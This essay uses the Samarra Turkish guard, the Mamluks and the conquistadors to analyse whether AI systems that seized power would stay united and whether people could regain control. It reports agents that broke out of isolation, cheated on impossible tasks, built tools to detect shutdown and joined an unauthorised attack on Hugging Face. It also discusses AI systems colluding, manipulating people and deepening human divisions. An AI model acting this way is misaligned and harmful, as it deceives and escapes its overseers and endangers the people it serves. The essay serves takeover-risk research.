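Historians seem to have largely ignored the paper, according to the Broadstreet post. They could dispute its account of how feudalism arose. For example, rulers were calling up landholders' troops long before Charlemagne, and charges by heavy cavalry became important only in the late eleventh or early twelfth century. But according to the post, the paper was probably ignored because many medievalists reject the whole idea of feudalism, not because of such errors. Elizabeth Brown complained in 1974 that feudalism had too many definitions, and Susan Reynolds argued in 1994 that later lawyers had largely invented the legal bond between lord and vassal on which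 it rested.

Neither complaint refutes the numbers. Kings could have reigned longer after the tenth century whatever historians call the system they lived under. A rival explanation for the same pattern is a stronger objection. Broadstreet's *The Rise of the Stationary Bandit* describes work by Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell on the rules of succession in Europe. Powerful men have little reason to stay loyal to a ruler who has no clear successor, because he may not live to reward them. If there is a known heir, they can expect him to honour the ruler's obligations to them.

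Samarra offers some support for this second explanation, because the commanders killed al-Mutawakkil when he seemed about to replace the heir they were counting on. Armies and inheritance both differed between Europe and the Islamic world, so it is hard to tell from the length of reigns alone how much each contributed.

The study also relies on the average length of rulers' reigns, which is the wrong measure for judging whether a ruling group will survive. A sultan's violent death shortens that average even if another Mamluk replaces him the next day. The Mamluks were unstable by this measure, but as a group they held Egypt for longer than many royal families have held a throne.

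### Did the Mamluks avoid having too many rivals?

Peter Turchin takes the opposite view in *Does History Cycle?*, calling the Mamluk regime "extremely stable" against internal disturbances. He identifies elite overproduction, in which more people come to expect high positions than there are positions to fill, as one of the main causes of conflict within societies. Ruling families usually grow with each generation, and members who miss out on high positions may turn against the others.

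Turchin argues that the Mamluks escaped this because their sons could not become Mamluks, so the size of the elite depended on how many slaves its members bought, not on how many children they had. He thinks this is why Egypt avoided the cycle of rising and decaying dynasties described by the historian Ibn Khaldun for three centuries. He adds that the regime even survived the Black Death.

A ruling class that recruits strangers and excludes its own children is helped to keep control because it does not fill up with idle heirs and can replace its losses after a plague. The guard at Samarra had no rule excluding its members' children, and the men who fought over the capital in 869 and 870 came from its second generation.

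But "extremely stable" is hard to square with the fate of the sultans. Limiting the number of soldiers does not limit competition for the throne, since any successful officer might hope to take it. Sultans and amirs also bought Mamluks for their own households, so each had a reason to buy more than his rivals did, and a limit would have worked only if someone could enforce it on all of them. In the years around the Black Death, which Turchin counts as evidence of resilience, the amirs were putting boys on the throne and removing them, so the political system was disturbed even though the Mamluks survived as a ruling group.

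Most of the commanders who died at Samarra in the 860s, including Utamish, Wasif and Bugha al-Sharabi, belonged to the first generation. Too many heirs therefore cannot explain why these men turned on one another, though it may help explain why the fighting continued after they died.

The Mamluks' rule in Egypt refutes the claim that infighting must bring a ruling group down, but two cases are too few to show why the Mamluks lasted and the guard at Samarra did not. The Mamluks had access to the throne, control of recruitment, a different system of pay and dangerous neighbours all at once, and the Muslim world had changed greatly since the ninth century. Their success is also the reason people compare them with the guard, while groups of soldiers who seized power and soon lost it attract less attention. An observer in Cairo in 1260, ten years after Turanshah's murder and with Aybak and Qutuz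 both dead, could reasonably have expected the Mamluks to end up like the Turks at Samarra.

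## Would AI systems that had taken power stay united?

Reed and Humzah Khan have already compared slave soldiers with AI, but their example was the Mamluks of Cairo. *al-Mamluk Takeover* treats the Mamluk coup of 1250 as a precedent for AI takeover because servants whom a state had created for its own purposes seized power from it. Half joking, it describes Mamluk training as an attempt at alignment, which means building AI systems whose goals match their makers' intentions. The boys spent ten to fifteen years learning war, administration and Arabic, and the sultan expected this training to make them loyal. They killed his heir when he threatened to purge their senior officers, much as an AI system might seek power to avoid shutdown. Reed and Khan also compare the Mamluks' later control over their own recruitment to AI systems copying and improving themselves without human help.

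The essay notes that the Abbasids began buying slave soldiers in the ninth century, then skips to Saladin's heirs, passing over the infighting at Samarra. It counts the rapid turnover of sultans in Cairo as an advantage because it kept any one family from establishing itself. It is doubtful that it did, since Qalawun's descendants held the throne for most of a century. Reed and Khan conclude that the Mamluks only had to be better at their jobs than anyone else and stay coordinated during a crisis. The guard at Samarra managed that in December 861, but its commanders began to destroy one another eighteen months later.

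No published work seems to apply Samarra to AI, so the comparison here is new and untested. It assumes AI dominance, meaning that AI systems rather than people hold the decisive power over force and resources. Much then depends on how many systems there are and how they differ. Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* allows for a single superintelligent agent, a swarm of identical agents, or a union or government of different ones. The guard's troubles are relevant only if there are several agents, because a single agent has no partner to betray.

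### Money, secrets and shifts in power

The guard's soldiers rioted when their pay stopped because they had nothing else to live on. AI systems would depend on electricity, chips and repairs, and might compete for these in a shortage. But whoever holds a copy of an idle AI system can start it again years later with nothing lost, so a temporary shortage need not cause a mutiny. The idle system would have to rely on the others' promise to restart it, though, and the soldiers of 865 rejected a similar promise from al-Musta'in about their pay.

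Abundant resources might not prevent conflict either. The provinces were still sending money when soldiers killed Utamish in 863. AI systems could probably use almost any amount of computing power, but how hard they would compete for it depends on their goals. A system that can achieve nearly all its goals with a small share has little to gain from fighting, while one that values the thousandth data centre as much as the first could always gain by taking another system's. Even that system would do better to divide the data centres than to destroy them in a war, so wanting more doesn't by itself explain why it would fight.

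Secrecy is a more likely cause of conflict between AI systems. Goldstein, who writes about war between AI and people, expects the two sides to misjudge each other's strength. Tests measure AI capabilities poorly, and nobody can reliably read a trained system's plans from its internal workings. The two sides would also use new weapons, with no earlier wars to learn from. Some of his reasons are weaker when both sides are AI systems, because they would decide at similar speeds and might analyse evidence in similar ways. But they would lack precedents too, and each could still gain by bluffing.

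A surprise attack might be less decisive among AI systems than it was at Samarra. Baghir's rivals only had to capture him to defeat him, but an AI system can keep copies in many places, and an attacker would have to find them all. That lowers the reward for striking first. The reward would rise if one system could cut off the power supply to all the others at once.

The fear of a shift in power carries over most directly to AI systems. Goldstein gives three reasons why they may gain strength quickly relative to people. They improve fairly predictably as developers add data and computing power, they sometimes acquire abilities suddenly, and they may improve themselves, with each gain speeding up the next. Between two AI systems, the danger is that one gains strength faster than the other.

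Suppose two systems start with equal power. One doubles its power every four months and the other every six, and each system's chance of winning a fight equals its share of their combined power.

| | Faster system's power | Slower system's power | Slower system's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| After one year | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| After two years | 64 | 16 | 20% |

In the simple version of Fearon's model, a fight that would destroy a quarter of the prize is worth starting to prevent the two-year shift of 30 percentage points, but not the one-year shift of 17. The growth rates are invented, but a modest difference that lasts could still give the slower-growing system a reason to attack while it has an even chance of winning.

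Gradual change is easier to manage because the rising side can make concessions as it grows. Goldstein cites later work by Fearon for this point and concludes that sudden leaps are the most dangerous. AI systems could agree to limit self-improvement, but any improvement the agreement allowed would still shift power. At Samarra, the commanders reacted to much smaller changes. Bugha al-Sharabi moved against Baghir when the caliph proposed giving Baghir new palace duties, before Baghir had taken them up.

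### Death, followers and subordinates

AI systems need not grow old or catch a fever, as Bugha the Elder did in 862, so their offices need not pass to heirs who would have to establish their authority again. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do, could make institutions extremely durable. Such an institution could store a detailed description of its goals in many places, correct copying errors, and employ AI systems that pursue those goals competently for millions of years or more.

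This argument explains how a settlement between AI systems could last, but not how systems with different goals would agree on whose goals to store. It also doesn't remove succession altogether, because systems that build a stronger successor must decide what it will aim at. Systems that expect to lose that decision have a reason to act before the successor is ready. The commanders were in a similar position before they killed al-Mutawakkil. The systems would also have to know how to give a successor the goals they had chosen, which people cannot yet do reliably.

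AI systems could have their own form of personal followings. A faction might consist of all the copies of one model, or of every system running in one company's data centres. Rival companies could unintentionally divide AI systems by building separate models on separate machines, much as al-Mu'tasim divided his guard by housing it in separate quarters.

Copies of a model might desert less readily than the soldiers at Samarra, where Salih lost most of his men in a day. If copies do not desert, everyone can estimate a faction's strength more accurately, and the coalition model of Acemoglu and colleagues, which assumes fixed amounts of power, fits AI better than it fits the guard. That could make a balance of power last, but it could also make a war harder to end, since desertion quickly ended several of the fights at Samarra.

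AI systems already hand parts of their work to other AI systems. Whether these subordinates would have grievances depends on their goals. One that shared its superior's goals would have no reason to demand back pay or a new commander, but one that obeyed only under supervision would give its superior the same problem that the caliphs had with the guard and the commanders had with their own rank and file.

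### Copies, readable code and merged goals

Copies with identical goals would avoid most of these troubles, because none of them would care which one held power. Two copies that both aim to cure a disease, for example, agree on what should happen, and either can give way to the other. But identical copies do not always have identical goals. If each copy aims to pass *its own* test, only the first copy benefits when the first copy passes. Their similarity does not make them allies, just as it does not for two brothers who each want to be caliph.

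Copies that start out the same may also diverge as they receive different instructions, remember different events and draw different conclusions. A group of copies could keep comparing themselves with a stored original and correct any drift, but a member would then need the power to correct the others, and the group would have to trust that member.

Systems with different goals would need some other reason to trust each other. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* describes two reasons that are popular among people who think about AI risk. A system is "misaligned" here if its goals conflict with people's, and systems are "mutually misaligned" if their goals also conflict with each other's.

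One reason AI systems might stay united is that very good reasoners may reason alike. For a given situation and goal there is a best action, so systems that get better at finding it should come to think in similar ways. Each could then predict the others by examining its own reasoning, and infer that they will keep or break a bargain just as it does. Since all of them keeping the bargain looks better than all of them cheating, they would all keep it, perhaps without communicating.

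This works best when the parties are in the same position. In the coalition example, where members are named for their power, Three and Five can reason identically and agree that Five will expel Three once only the two of them remain. This lets Three predict the betrayal but gives Five no reason to refrain from it. The argument can still hold if both had bound themselves before they knew which would be stronger, but AI systems that have just taken power would presumably already know.

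The other reason is that AI systems might read each other's code. They could then work out each other's goals and build a successor whose goals are a weighted combination of theirs. They would all hand their resources to this successor, which would keep the peace.

Such a merger would solve the problem faced by the two commanders dividing 100 dinars. Their agreement failed because one of them would soon be strong enough to break it. If both had given up their power to a single successor, no rival would have been left to break it.

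The weights need care, however. Let *x* be the share of all resources that goes to the first system's goals, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. If each additional unit is worth as much as the last, the successor maximises

0.6*x* + 0.4(1 − *x*)

which is largest when *x* is 1, so the first system gets everything. If additional units are worth less and less, for example because value follows the logarithm of the share, the successor maximises

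0.6 ln *x* + 0.4 ln(1 − *x*)

and the best value of *x* is 0.6. A weighted sum therefore shares things out only between systems that care less about each extra unit. Insatiable systems, which have the most to gain from fighting, would have to write fixed shares into the successor instead.

They would also have to agree on the weights, and each would gain by exaggerating its strength. According to the essay, a system might sabotage the successor in its own favour while they were building it, but people sometimes manage to make treaties, and cryptography might let each party approve the successor only if it has the promised goals. Even if that could prove the successor's goals, it would be harder to prove that nobody has kept a hidden copy or an undeclared data centre in reserve.

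### Doubts about an AI side

The same essay also makes a simpler argument that doesn't depend on readable code. Powerful parties that hate each other often combine against weaker ones because they can negotiate faster among themselves. The essay imagines a tribe that tries to play two colonising nations off against each other. Between the tribe's meetings with them, the two nations meet many times, learn what the tribe has offered and make each other better offers, until they end up sharing the tribe's land. On this view, AI systems would be in the same position as the two nations when dealing with humans.

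A commenter answered that real colonisers fought each other constantly, with local peoples on both sides. The commenter accepted that misaligned AI systems might form an alliance, but compared it to that of the Axis powers in the Second World War, who would almost certainly have fought each other if they had won. Meanwhile, the commenter suggested, AI systems whose goals partly matched people's might form a rival coalition that included people.

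Both sides can find support at Samarra because they are discussing different stages. The Turkish commanders combined against al-Mutawakkil despite their rivalries, as the essay would predict, but they had no settlement for what came next, as the commenter would predict. An alliance to take power is evidence that its members preferred winning together to losing separately, but it is little evidence of how they would divide power afterward.

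Another commenter doubted that the systems could conspire at all. Engineers usually give software one small request at a time and clear its memory afterwards, so a system that has just checked a patient's treatment would have no memory of its previous job and no time to negotiate. This practice might prevent a takeover if developers kept to it, but it is less relevant under AI dominance, when people would no longer decide how the systems run.

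Another argument against a united AI bloc is economic. AI systems with different goals and unequal strength would have reason to fear that others would steal from them, and so would want secure property rights. A system that helped rob one owner would weaken the rule that protected its own possessions. Older systems would have to be especially careful, because newer ones would overtake them.

Samarra shows why the wish for secure property may not be enough to keep a ruling group united. Every commander had estates to lose, yet Wasif profited from Itakh's fall by taking over one of his posts. The commanders would all have been safer if they had defended a common rule, but when one fell, another could gain immediately by taking his place.

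Somebody has to enforce such a rule. Goldstein sketches how AI systems might create an authority of their own. They could begin with strikes or shared research, learn to make decisions by voting, and then pay for police to protect ordinary systems from rogue ones. Taxes backed by the threat of force could follow. The police would have to be stronger than any single system, so the others would depend on their restraint, as the commanders had depended on al-Mutawakkil's. Readable code could help if it let the systems check what their police would do before arming them.

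If AI systems did fight, they might still limit the damage. Goldstein illustrates the choice with a game in which each side can wage limited or total war. Each receives 0.4 if both wage limited war and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one wages limited war, it receives nothing and the other receives 0.3. Let *q* be the chance that the opponent wages limited war. Limited war then has an expected value of 0.4*q*, and total war has an expected value of 0.3*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*), so limited war is the better choice only if *q* is greater than one half.

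Each side therefore needs a reason to expect restraint from the other. People often find one in focal points, which are obvious stopping places such as a coastline or the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. Goldstein worries that AI systems and people would share too few focal points, since an AI system may have no cities or civilians. But two AI systems that learned from the same human writing might share many.

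### What groups of AI agents have done

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has accidentally provided some evidence for this. Noze's *Agents coordinating without being told to*, an investigation published on 4 September 2026, found that OpenAI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps on their own, had coordinated on a public wiki without instructions to do so. They settled on a meeting point, traded answers, built tools to tell when they were about to be shut down, and left instructions for later agents. Noze attributes the coordination to a focal point, a choice each agent could expect the others to make, and not to consciousness.

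A larger incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test their hacking ability. It meant to keep the agents isolated from each other. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. About 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

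The other 500 were not necessarily dissenters. On the afternoon when the attack peaked, the great majority of the agents in contact were taking part. At least one stayed out because it judged the attack malicious. But the 1,200 were a small and unusual part of all the agents launched. Most of the 1,200 had been given tasks that were mistakenly made impossible, and went looking for ways to cheat.

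The agents organised themselves quickly. One became the main coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total during its active periods. The investigators sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work from it, directly or through others. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the exchange, which had the same task but a smaller budget and passed on its research. The agents also developed conventions for vetoing plans, stopping work and deciding who was responsible for what.

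Some agents risked failing their own tests to gather information for the rest. Andrew Hall, who studies political economy at the AI company Anthropic, called this "rational sacrifice", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). One agent reasoned that it should obey the collective, then tried to delay, but seems to have been persuaded to run an experiment that would make it fail its test. No commander at Samarra is known to have done anything similar for the other commanders.

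The sacrifice may have been smaller than it sounds. Many agents wrongly believed that the scorer would disqualify them because they had already seen an answer they should not have had, so they would have expected to lose little by volunteering. Others may have helped because they expected help in return, which would make the collective depend more on exchange than on loyalty.

Most of the agents were also copies of one model. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the same title attributes roughly 5 per cent of the activity to a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest to an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. In May, OpenAI was reportedly training a model to collaborate with other agents. If that was the unreleased model, the cooperation is less surprising. The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and relied on AI, chiefly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the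 material. Mother Jones points out that they noticed no lies in its analysis but were not confident that they would have caught them.

Experiments show less harmony. DigiconAsia describes a study in which the company Emergence AI ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for up to fifteen days. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mix of models. The agents could pass laws, share out resources and build institutions.

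| Model in the town | Survival | Crimes | Votes on proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All ten survived | 0 | 98% approved |
| Gemini 3 Flash | All ten survived | 683 | Not reported |
| GPT-5 Mini | All died within a week | 2 | Not reported |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Collapsed within four days | 183 | 80% approved |
| Mixed | Seven of ten died | 352 | 63% approved |

Agents based on Claude committed no crimes when they lived only with each other, but began to steal and intimidate in the mixed town. This fits the idea that different models have more trouble living together. The other single-model towns give a reason not to rely on that idea, because Gemini's agents committed almost twice as many crimes as the mixed group. If their town ran for the full fifteen days, they averaged about 46 crimes a day, as did Grok's agents. Sharing a model evidently did not give these agents a common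 interest. There was apparently only one town of each kind, so chance could also account for much of the difference. The agents in GPT-5 Mini's town died because they neglected basic needs, not because they fought.

*Colosseum* (2026) studies how groups split by giving language-model agents a joint task and checking whether some of them form a smaller coalition that pursues its own aim at the expense of the whole. When agents had a secret channel, most of the models tested tended to collude without being prompted to. But the agents often agreed in their messages to collude and then chose actions that did not carry out the plan. They may have remained loyal to the joint task or been bad at following through, but in either case a partner could not have relied on what they said.

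### Sharing an answer and sharing power

The July incident is the most impressive of these cases, but it is weak evidence of how AI systems would divide power. The agents were looking for a way to fool a scorer, which all 700 could use in full, so expelling half of them would have gained the others nothing. But when one system controls territory or computing capacity, the others cannot. If 700 members shared that power equally, each would have 1/700 of it, and a bare majority of 351 could almost double its members' shares by expelling the rest.

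Each agent would also stop when its run ended, so none had to worry that a helpful partner would later be strong enough to destroy it. Partners who expect to deal with each other for a long time can reward good behaviour, which favours cooperation, but they also have time to become dangerous to one another. An agent that gave up its test score also lost far less than a system would lose by surrendering its means of defending itself.

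A better experiment would let a group of agents win a prize together and then let any majority exclude the others from it. Researchers could repeat the division many times, let some agents grow stronger between rounds, compare copies of one model with a mixture of different models, and vary whether the agents can check each other's promises. If the groups stayed together under those conditions, that would be much stronger evidence for unity than a joint attack on an outside target.

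The commanders at Samarra would have done well in a test of joint action, because Wasif, Bugha al-Sharabi and Baghir worked together to kill al-Mutawakkil. But a little over three years later, Wasif and Bugha had Baghir killed.

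## Would fighting among AI systems give people back control?

The killing of Baghir in 865 did not help the caliph al-Musta'in, who fled Samarra within days and abdicated less than a year later. Later caliphs who helped one commander destroy another also lost their thrones. Even if AI systems in power fought each other, people would not necessarily gain from it.

People would gain little by just watching AI systems fight. Suppose AI systems hold 90 per cent of the world's military strength and people hold 10 per cent. Even a war that never touched people would have to destroy eight-ninths of the AI systems' strength to make the two sides equal. A real war would probably also hit power stations and ports that people need. A reader of Reed and Khan's essay on the Mamluks made a similar point with a Thai proverb about fighting elephants that trample the grass. The reader thought the harm to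 people might not depend much on which AI system won.

### Selling help to one side

People might do better by taking sides when AI systems fight. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* makes most of this hopeful argument by comparing AI systems to Hernán Cortés, the Spaniard who conquered the Aztec empire in Mexico between 1519 and 1521.

The essay imagines several AI factions that are all gaining strength relative to people. Data centres are valuable and lightly defended, so whichever faction seizes them first gets ahead of the others. But seizing them starts a war with people, perhaps before the faction is strong enough to win. A faction that fears its rivals may attack early anyway, as Cortés did to get ahead of other Europeans. People might then defeat it. They might also be able to bargain with the factions, because a faction with human allies can attack sooner.

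A premature attack by an AI system helps people only before AI dominance, while people still hold most of the power. Trading their help to rival AI systems might also work afterwards, but each step of that plan could fail.

Fighting among AI systems could give people back control only if the rivals needed people as allies. If the larger side always wins and two AI factions hold 48 and 42 per cent of all power, the people with the other 10 per cent can decide the war. If the factions hold 60 and 30 per cent, people make no difference. Even in the close case, most people would have to join the weaker faction to change the result. If people with 3 of the 10 points join the stronger faction and everyone else joins the weaker one, the stronger faction still wins by 51 to 49.

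The allies must also be able to demand something in return for their help. A faction that is unsure of winning has reason to offer people good terms, but also to frighten them. Cortés, for example, relied heavily on terror. The essay points out that an AI system that could easily overpower people would have no use for torture, while one that was less sure of winning might use it to make them submit.

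Finally, the bargain has to hold after the war. Once the weaker faction has won with people's help, it no longer needs them and is still about four times as strong as they are, which is the commitment problem again. The essay suggests that AI systems might keep their promises to earn a reputation for honesty, and says that the Spanish gave their allies substantial long-term benefits. But a reputation is most useful while there are other potential allies to impress, so it would protect people least after the last rival was defeated.

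A faction could also treat people well without giving them control. To regain control, people would have to demand something the faction could not easily take back, such as command of its power supply, and the faction would have strong reason to refuse.

### Conquerors who fought one another

The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) used the same conquest in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* to argue that infighting need not stop a takeover. Cortés invaded Mexico with about 500 men, in defiance of his superiors. While he was holding the Aztec emperor hostage, a Spanish force twice the size of his own landed to arrest him. He left 200 men in the capital, defeated the new force in a surprise attack and took the survivors into his army. For the final assault in 1521 he had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 native allies.

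Francisco Pizarro invaded the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers and later fought a civil war against other Spaniards. Assassins killed him in 1541, but by 1572 Spain had complete control of the region. As in Mamluk Egypt, the leaders had little personal security, but the group kept its hold on the conquered.

Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler did the reverse and allied with some Spaniards against the others. He thinks the Spaniards were partly better at strategy and diplomacy, and otherwise supposes that they were "united in the ways that mattered". That explains little unless we can say beforehand which ways matter. In Cortés's case, a more specific reason is that the quarrel hardly weakened the Spanish side, because the losers joined the winner.

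The Inca ruler Manco resembled the caliph al-Muhtadi. He began as a Spanish puppet, then escaped and led a revolt that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements. But he could not retake the capital, his followers' loyalty faded, and he retreated.

*Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next battle. The most important of these allies were the Tlaxcalans, who joined Cortés against the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and took control of the whole region. A commenter on the talk noted that the Tlaxcalans nevertheless kept a favoured status and were treated better than others. But they had sided with the newcomers against a native empire, so their position was more like that of people who use AI against human enemies than that of people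 who exploit a war between AI systems.

Critics objected that Kokotajlo, who writes that he is not a historian, had neglected smallpox, which killed mainly native people. He first conceded that such conquests might need a period of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three long histories. His third case supports him, since the Portuguese commander Afonso seized ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 without help from plague or civil war, although he too had Portuguese rivals.

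All three men came from overseas and met people who knew little about them. AI systems, by contrast, would be taking power from the people who built them, and those people might find the systems' weaknesses more easily. The three conquests show that infighting among conquerors does not always save the conquered, but they do not show how often it does. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that the Aztecs could have beaten Cortés if events had gone slightly differently, but would still have lost to European colonisation in the long run.

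### What the Abbasids had left

The Abbasids did recover part of their power after 870, and they had several advantages that the Inca and the Aztecs lacked.

One advantage the caliphs had was a title that nobody else could hold. People have a similar monopoly now, because only a person can be a president, a judge or a general. AI systems that ruled through a human president would need that person much as the commanders needed a caliph.

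This would last only while somebody with power cared about the title. Human soldiers and officials might care, but if AI systems did those jobs, a president's signature would matter only if the systems still treated it as binding. Titles can lose their authority among people too, as the caliph's had by the time the Mamluks took power. A title also protects very few people. The guard needed only one living Abbasid at a time, and AI systems would need only a handful of figureheads out of eight billion people.

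The family also had al-Muwaffaq, a prince who had already led part of the guard in war. Al-Muhtadi had the title and a good reputation but no officers of his own, and he died. The equivalent of al-Muwaffaq would be a person whose orders some of the AI systems actually followed, or the head of an army that could fight without AI. Under AI dominance, such an army would be too weak to win alone. It might tip the balance between two factions for a while, but it would fall behind as AI systems improved their weapons. Loyal AI systems could keep up, so their help would be useful for longer. But somebody would have had to build them to be loyal before the takeover, so that earlier work would have done more than the fighting to give people back control.

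The Zanj revolt and Ya'qub's invasion gave the dynasty and the guard a common enemy. This helped the Abbasids because al-Muwaffaq was there to lead the army. In Egypt, the threat of invasion did not bring back the old dynasty. A hostile AI faction might likewise lead other AI systems and people to cooperate, but people would benefit only if they were useful in the fight, and only until it ended. If people rebelled, they could become the common enemy that united the AI systems.

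Lastly, the rank and file distrusted their commanders and asked for a brother of the caliph to lead them. Weaker AI systems that feared stronger ones might also prefer a human judge, since a person could not easily use the position to dominate them. But a judge without the means to use force could not make the stronger systems obey, just as the caliphs of the 860s could not control their commanders.

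The soldiers also depended on taxpayers, as AI systems now depend on the people who supply their electricity, chips and repairs. At Samarra this dependence helped the dynasty more than it helped the taxpayers. Workers have bargaining power only if they can refuse to work, and a ruler with weapons can punish them for refusing.

### How long AI systems would need people

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee discuss when AI might become self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems could keep increasing their own numbers even if every person died. Cotra, who helped investigate the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, thinks this is nearly imminent, while Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, thinks it might never happen. Much depends on how fast robots improve and on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that workers have but nobody has written down.

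The answer also depends on how much of the economy AI systems would have to replace. In an online debate about AI takeover, one participant argued that AI systems would need robots to run power stations, drive lorries, gather materials and build more robots. That would take at least many thousands of humanlike robots, and probably no more than a million. Another replied that AI systems could run for decades on existing chips and salvaged parts while they built whatever was missing. If so, people could lose their bargaining power long before AI systems could do everything people do.

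Some people expect AI systems to keep trading with humans. They argue that as long as no single system holds nearly all the power, a takeover is risky, and a powerful system can usually get what it wants more easily by working within the law. Critics reply that human conquerors often kept the conquered alive because they wanted workers, but victorious AI systems would soon have no economic use for people.

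The case for trade is convincing while people still make things that AI systems need, but much weaker once they don't. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of skilled work with one cent's worth of electricity. Nobody would have a reason to pay a person more than a cent for the same hour, and a person cannot live on that. People might live by renting out what they own, such as land or data centres. But they could not defend their property, so they would depend on AI systems enforcing the law for reasons of their own, and even a good income from rent would not put them back in control.

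### Divisions among people

AI systems could also exploit disagreements among people. In another online exchange, a participant who had used the conquistador comparison imagined that China and the United States each had AI systems that did not share people's goals. In this scenario, each country's systems persuade the people around them that the other country's systems are worse, and most people obey out of fear even though they distrust their own. The AI systems then fight each other through the two countries until one system or coalition wins.

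The other participant hoped people could have several AI systems watch one another, as dictators set up rival security forces to prevent coups. But such arrangements tend to make armies less effective, so a country in an arms race might not use them.

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) presents an early mathematical model of how division weakens people. The conflict it models is between a group that wants to limit AI to helping workers and a group, including AI companies, that wants AI to replace them. Applying the model to AI systems in power would extend it beyond that conflict.

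In the model, one side has *m* equal parts and the other has *n*. The second side is *s* times as strong in total. They fight one battle at a time, part against part, and in the simplest version each side's chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of the part it sends. The first side wins the war if its victories outnumber its defeats by *n*, and loses if its defeats outnumber its victories by *m*. If *x* = *sm*/*n*, its chance of winning is

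(1 − *x*ᵐ) / (1 − *x*ᵐ⁺ⁿ)

or *m*/(*m* + *n*) when *x* is exactly 1. If AI systems are twice as strong as people, the formula gives people these chances:

| | AI systems united | AI systems in two parts | AI systems in four parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People united | 33% | 33% | 52% |
| People in two parts | 24% | 20% | 33% |
| People in four parts | 12% | 6% | 6% |

If people stay united, they gain nothing when the AI systems split in two, because each opponent is weaker but people have to beat both. They gain a lot when the AI systems split in four. But if both sides split in four, people's chance of winning is 6 per cent, compared with 33 per cent if both are united, because a longer series of battles makes the stronger side more likely to win.

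Park and Tegmark prove that against a sufficiently strong opponent, complete unity always gives the best chance. But their model leaves out the main hope behind the argument for taking sides, which is that part of one side will fight its own allies or join the enemy.

To explain why people might not unite, they suppose that every member must pay a cost *c* now and that any member can veto the agreement. Victory then brings each member a benefit *b* in every later period, and *r* measures how heavily the member discounts the future. A member agrees if

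(*b*/*c*) × (increase in the chance of winning) / (*e*ʳ − 1) > 1

If four groups of people unite against four groups of AI systems, the people's chance rises from 6 to 52 per cent. When *b* equals *c*, unity is worth about nine times what a patient member (*r* = 0.05) gives up for it. It is worth only about a quarter of what an impatient member (*r* = 1) gives up, so that member vetoes it.

Impatience is one of five obstacles to unity in the model. People may also underestimate how much defeat would harm them, or expect to benefit from the other side's victory. Others may see no point in making sacrifices for unity because they think either defeat or victory is certain. An AI faction could therefore discourage unity by telling some people that resistance is hopeless and others that they face no threat. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* also suggests that AI systems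 might manipulate information to deepen divisions and weaken trust in institutions.

The historical evidence in the paper illustrates the model but does not test it. For example, the packaging industry and its associates founded Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter group. Its campaigns made packaging waste look like the fault of individuals and divided environmentalists over whether to clean up litter or fight the packaging itself. Park and Tegmark also collect remarks by AI executives that could have similar effects, but accept that these do not prove the executives meant to divide anyone. The veto is also a harsh assumption, since people can often form a useful alliance without including everyone.

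The Abbasids were divided as the model describes, because some of them expected to benefit from the guard's power. Al-Mu'tazz accepted the throne from soldiers who were at war with his cousin, and the same guard later deposed him.
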